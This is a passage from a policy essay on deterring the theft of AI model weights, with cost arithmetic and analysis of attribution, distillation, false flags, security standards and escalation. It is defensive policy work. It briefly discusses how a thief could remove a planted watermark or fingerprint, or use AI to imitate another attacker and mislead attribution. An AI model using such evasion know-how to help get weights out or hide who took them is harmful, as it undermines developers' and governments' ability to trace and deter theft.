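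If the chance of noticing the theft were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the expected cost in the example would fall to 12.5. Raising the chance of naming the thief to 0.8 would lift it only to 17. The improved security, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of 20, would no longer be enough by itself to deter the theft. But if that security came with monitoring that raised the chance of noticing to 0.3, the expected cost would be 27.5, more than the attacker's expected gain.

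States probably have a good chance of stealing model weights now. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below SL3, which is too low to stop skilled government hackers.

Developers can penalize a theft without government help by tightening their security afterward. They only have to notice the theft, not identify the thief. Banerjee suggests that a thief might therefore get only one chance, but would not be surprised if attackers got many. Stolen models soon fall behind, so losing further chances matters to a state that wants a fresh copy every few months.

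The threat of exposure may keep the state from selling access or publishing the weights, but the state can still train new models on the stolen model's answers, a practice called distillation, and release those. The developer might recognise a pattern it had planted in the original model, such as the secret sentence structures that Sun and colleagues found could survive distillation. But the state's companies could then admit to distillation but not theft, and accusations of distillation have so far done Chinese developers little harm.

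### A state passes a stolen model to a proxy that attacks

Here the victim will probably notice the attack but is unlikely to name the right party. Investigators have to identify the group that carried it out and then the state behind that group, while tracing the model leads to a developer that neither carried out nor backed the attack.

AI may also remove some of the clues investigators use to identify attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that attribution could become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools, or if AI can imitate another attacker's style. Investigators have also long treated sophistication as a sign that a state is responsible. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported that two Chinese undergraduates had used AI to produce more than a dozen potential zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) in a month. A government that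 still judged by sophistication might have blamed Beijing for their work.

A sponsor may need only a few days of confusion. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game on 21 July 2026 in which members of two congressional committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent that the organisers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. It first disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. When the American team protected ports and other transport hubs, the agent also attacked the software and services that shippers depend on. It was trying to delay American forces while leaving Washington unsure what the attacks meant.

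The game involved neither stolen weights nor a proxy, but the timing is relevant. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, and that was an easy case for attribution. A sponsor that wanted to delay operations at a port for four days could succeed before anyone identified it. The threat of punishment would then have to depend on what happened afterwards.

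Punishment is more likely to deter a very deadly attack. Lieber and Press's figures suggest that governments nearly always trace such attacks on the United States to a group, and a government is more likely to act on a visible disaster than on stolen weights. The threat should cover the attack whatever model the group used, because otherwise a sponsor could avoid punishment by giving the group an open-weight model instead of a stolen one.

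### An insider or a gang sells or publishes the weights

For an employee such as Linwei Ding, every step needed for punishment can succeed. For an outside group, the first step to fail is identifying the thief. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, years after they released the NSA's tools. If investigators name a foreign group, its home country may refuse to hand anyone over.

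Sellers face more risk than publishers because they have to find a buyer, who may be working with the police, as in the Chisinau uranium case. Brokers may also have assets that a government can freeze. Someone who posts a file anonymously doesn't have to meet anybody. An activist who thinks everyone should have the model may also care less about prison than a criminal would.

The deterrence condition also leaves out the harm that publication does to everyone else, because it counts only what the attacker gains and loses. An activist may gain little from posting the weights, but anyone could then have the model, and the harm may be enormous and irreversible. Suppose ten people could each leak a model, with an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. A threat that cut each person's chance to 1 per cent would still leave about a 10 per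 cent chance of a leak. This is a reason to limit how many people have access as well as to threaten those who do.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have faced a version of this problem in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members. At first, criminals were running cyberattacks with a fictional model, FlowGPT, and the officials had some leverage because they could deal with its developer, which had government backing. They lost this leverage when an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints appeared. The officials also lacked agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing.

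RAND ran other exercises about a biological crisis involving AI. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the results, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), containing advanced AI capabilities is probably not feasible, so players gave priority to medical countermeasures and detecting threats early. If they are right, once a thief has published the weights, a government has more to gain from protecting likely victims than from chasing copies.

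### A state attacks with its own model and says thieves took it

A state that says its model was stolen admits that the attacker used the model, but proving who ordered the attack is still difficult. Without that proof, other governments may refuse to support a penalty, which also makes punishment less likely.

Baliga and colleagues treat this excuse as a form of false flag, in which an attacker falsely claims that someone else imitated it. In their model, attackers are more likely to imitate an aggressive state, or one whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. For example, Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East, according to the NSA. So a state with a bad reputation may have the most believable excuse, because others have reasons to pose as it.

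When a state first reported a theft is useful evidence. A government that warned others before the attack is more believable than one that mentions the theft only after somebody traces the model. A government that kept quiet has to explain why it warned nobody that a dangerous model had been stolen. It could say it had only just found out, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that.

If outside inspectors had certified that a state's laboratory could stop most state hackers, few people would believe the state's claim that a gang had stolen its model weights. A state that wanted to keep that excuse available would therefore have a reason to refuse inspection.

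| Case | What fails first | What fingerprints add | What security standards add | What liability adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses the model in secret | Noticing the theft | Nothing, unless the state releases the model or one trained on it | Most of the deterrence, through fewer successful thefts and more alarms | A reason for the developer to guard its weights, but little effect on the thief |
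| A state arms a proxy | Naming the sponsor | A link to the developer, which may mislead | Fewer stolen models to pass on, and a shorter list of likely thieves | Possible compensation when the sponsor is out of reach |
| An insider or gang sells or publishes | Naming the thief, unless it is an insider | Proof that a published file is a copy, and whose copy leaked if each was marked differently | Protection against most criminals, and limits on what one employee can do | A reason to vet staff and restrict access |
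| A state blames thieves for its own attack | Proving who gave the order | Little, since the state admits the model is its own | A way to test the story, if outsiders inspect | No excuse if the state answers for theft too, but robbed states also pay |

Liability in the last row would have to fall on the state, because its courts are unlikely to rule against a developer it controls.

### Doubt and escalation

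In the example, a government that had raised its chance of naming thieves to 0.8 would gain no deterrence if the attacker still believed the chance was 0.5. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but cannot always tell who attacked. In some versions of the model, even unreliable signals help to deter the attacker. A government therefore has a reason to advertise its abilities even when an attacker cannot verify them, although bluffs that attackers see through would presumably reduce its credibility.

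A larger penalty can deter less, because fear of retaliation can make the government less willing to impose it. Suppose that doubling the threatened penalty in the example from 500 to 1,000 cut the chance of follow-through from 0.3 to 0.1. Then q would fall to 0.025, and the expected cost would fall from 42.5 to 30.

In a formal model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, a defender always benefits from gaining a more destructive way to retaliate, while gaining a milder one can sometimes weaken deterrence. But the model ends after one round of retaliation, so the attacker never gets to respond. Their advice to policymakers in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* is more cautious. They warn that "swinging a big cudgel in response to every cyberattack" can hit the wrong party and escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

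### What it costs to accuse the wrong party

A government that punishes an innocent state may lose an ally, provoke retaliation and leave the real thief untouched. It should punish a suspect only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

where

- p is the chance that the suspect is guilty;
- G is what the government gains by punishing a guilty party;
- L is what it loses by punishing an innocent one.

Defenders follow this rule in Baliga and colleagues' model, which uses slightly different notation. If G and L are equal, the government needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If the loss from punishing an innocent nuclear power would be nine times the gain from punishing a guilty one, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. In that case, an intelligence finding of "likely", which means at most 80 per cent, would not be enough.

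A victim may also blame someone for an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The supposed hackers were testers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party to imitate Russians. AI companies pay for similar tests, and one of these could also set off an alarm about stolen weights.

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because a suspect that may be punished anyway adds less to its risk by stealing. In the worked example, raising q to 0.12 deterred the theft. Suppose the government reached 0.12 partly by accusing its usual suspect more readily, so that the suspect had a 0.05 chance of punishment even when it stole nothing. Theft would then add only 0.07 to its risk, an expected loss of 35. Adding the cost of trying brings the total to 40, which is less than the expected gain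 of 50, so the suspect would do better by stealing.

Even improving the evidence can backfire. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, an attacker's gain from an attack is a third of what it would lose from retaliation. An attack raises an alarm three-quarters of the time, but alarms also go off a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. The defender wants to retaliate only if the suspect is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Under these conditions, the attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities.

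Now the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that appears in a quarter of attacks and never in a false alarm. This improves the defender's evidence, but the attacker strikes at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. An alarm without the code now looks more like a false one, so the defender retaliates after such alarms only half as often as before.

A watermark in a model's output could have the same effect. Investigators who expected to find it might take its absence as a sign that the attacker had used a different model, which would benefit a thief who had removed the watermark.

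Baliga and colleagues recommend that a government commit in advance to retaliating more after some kinds of attack, but perhaps less when the source is especially ambiguous. They would aim the extra threats at the adversaries who are easiest to deter, not at the most aggressive. The easiest to deter are those whose attacks are easy to attribute, or who would respond most to a slightly greater risk of retaliation. Among people who might steal or trade in model weights, that description fits employees, brokers and investors with property in the United States much better than it fits a foreign intelligence service.
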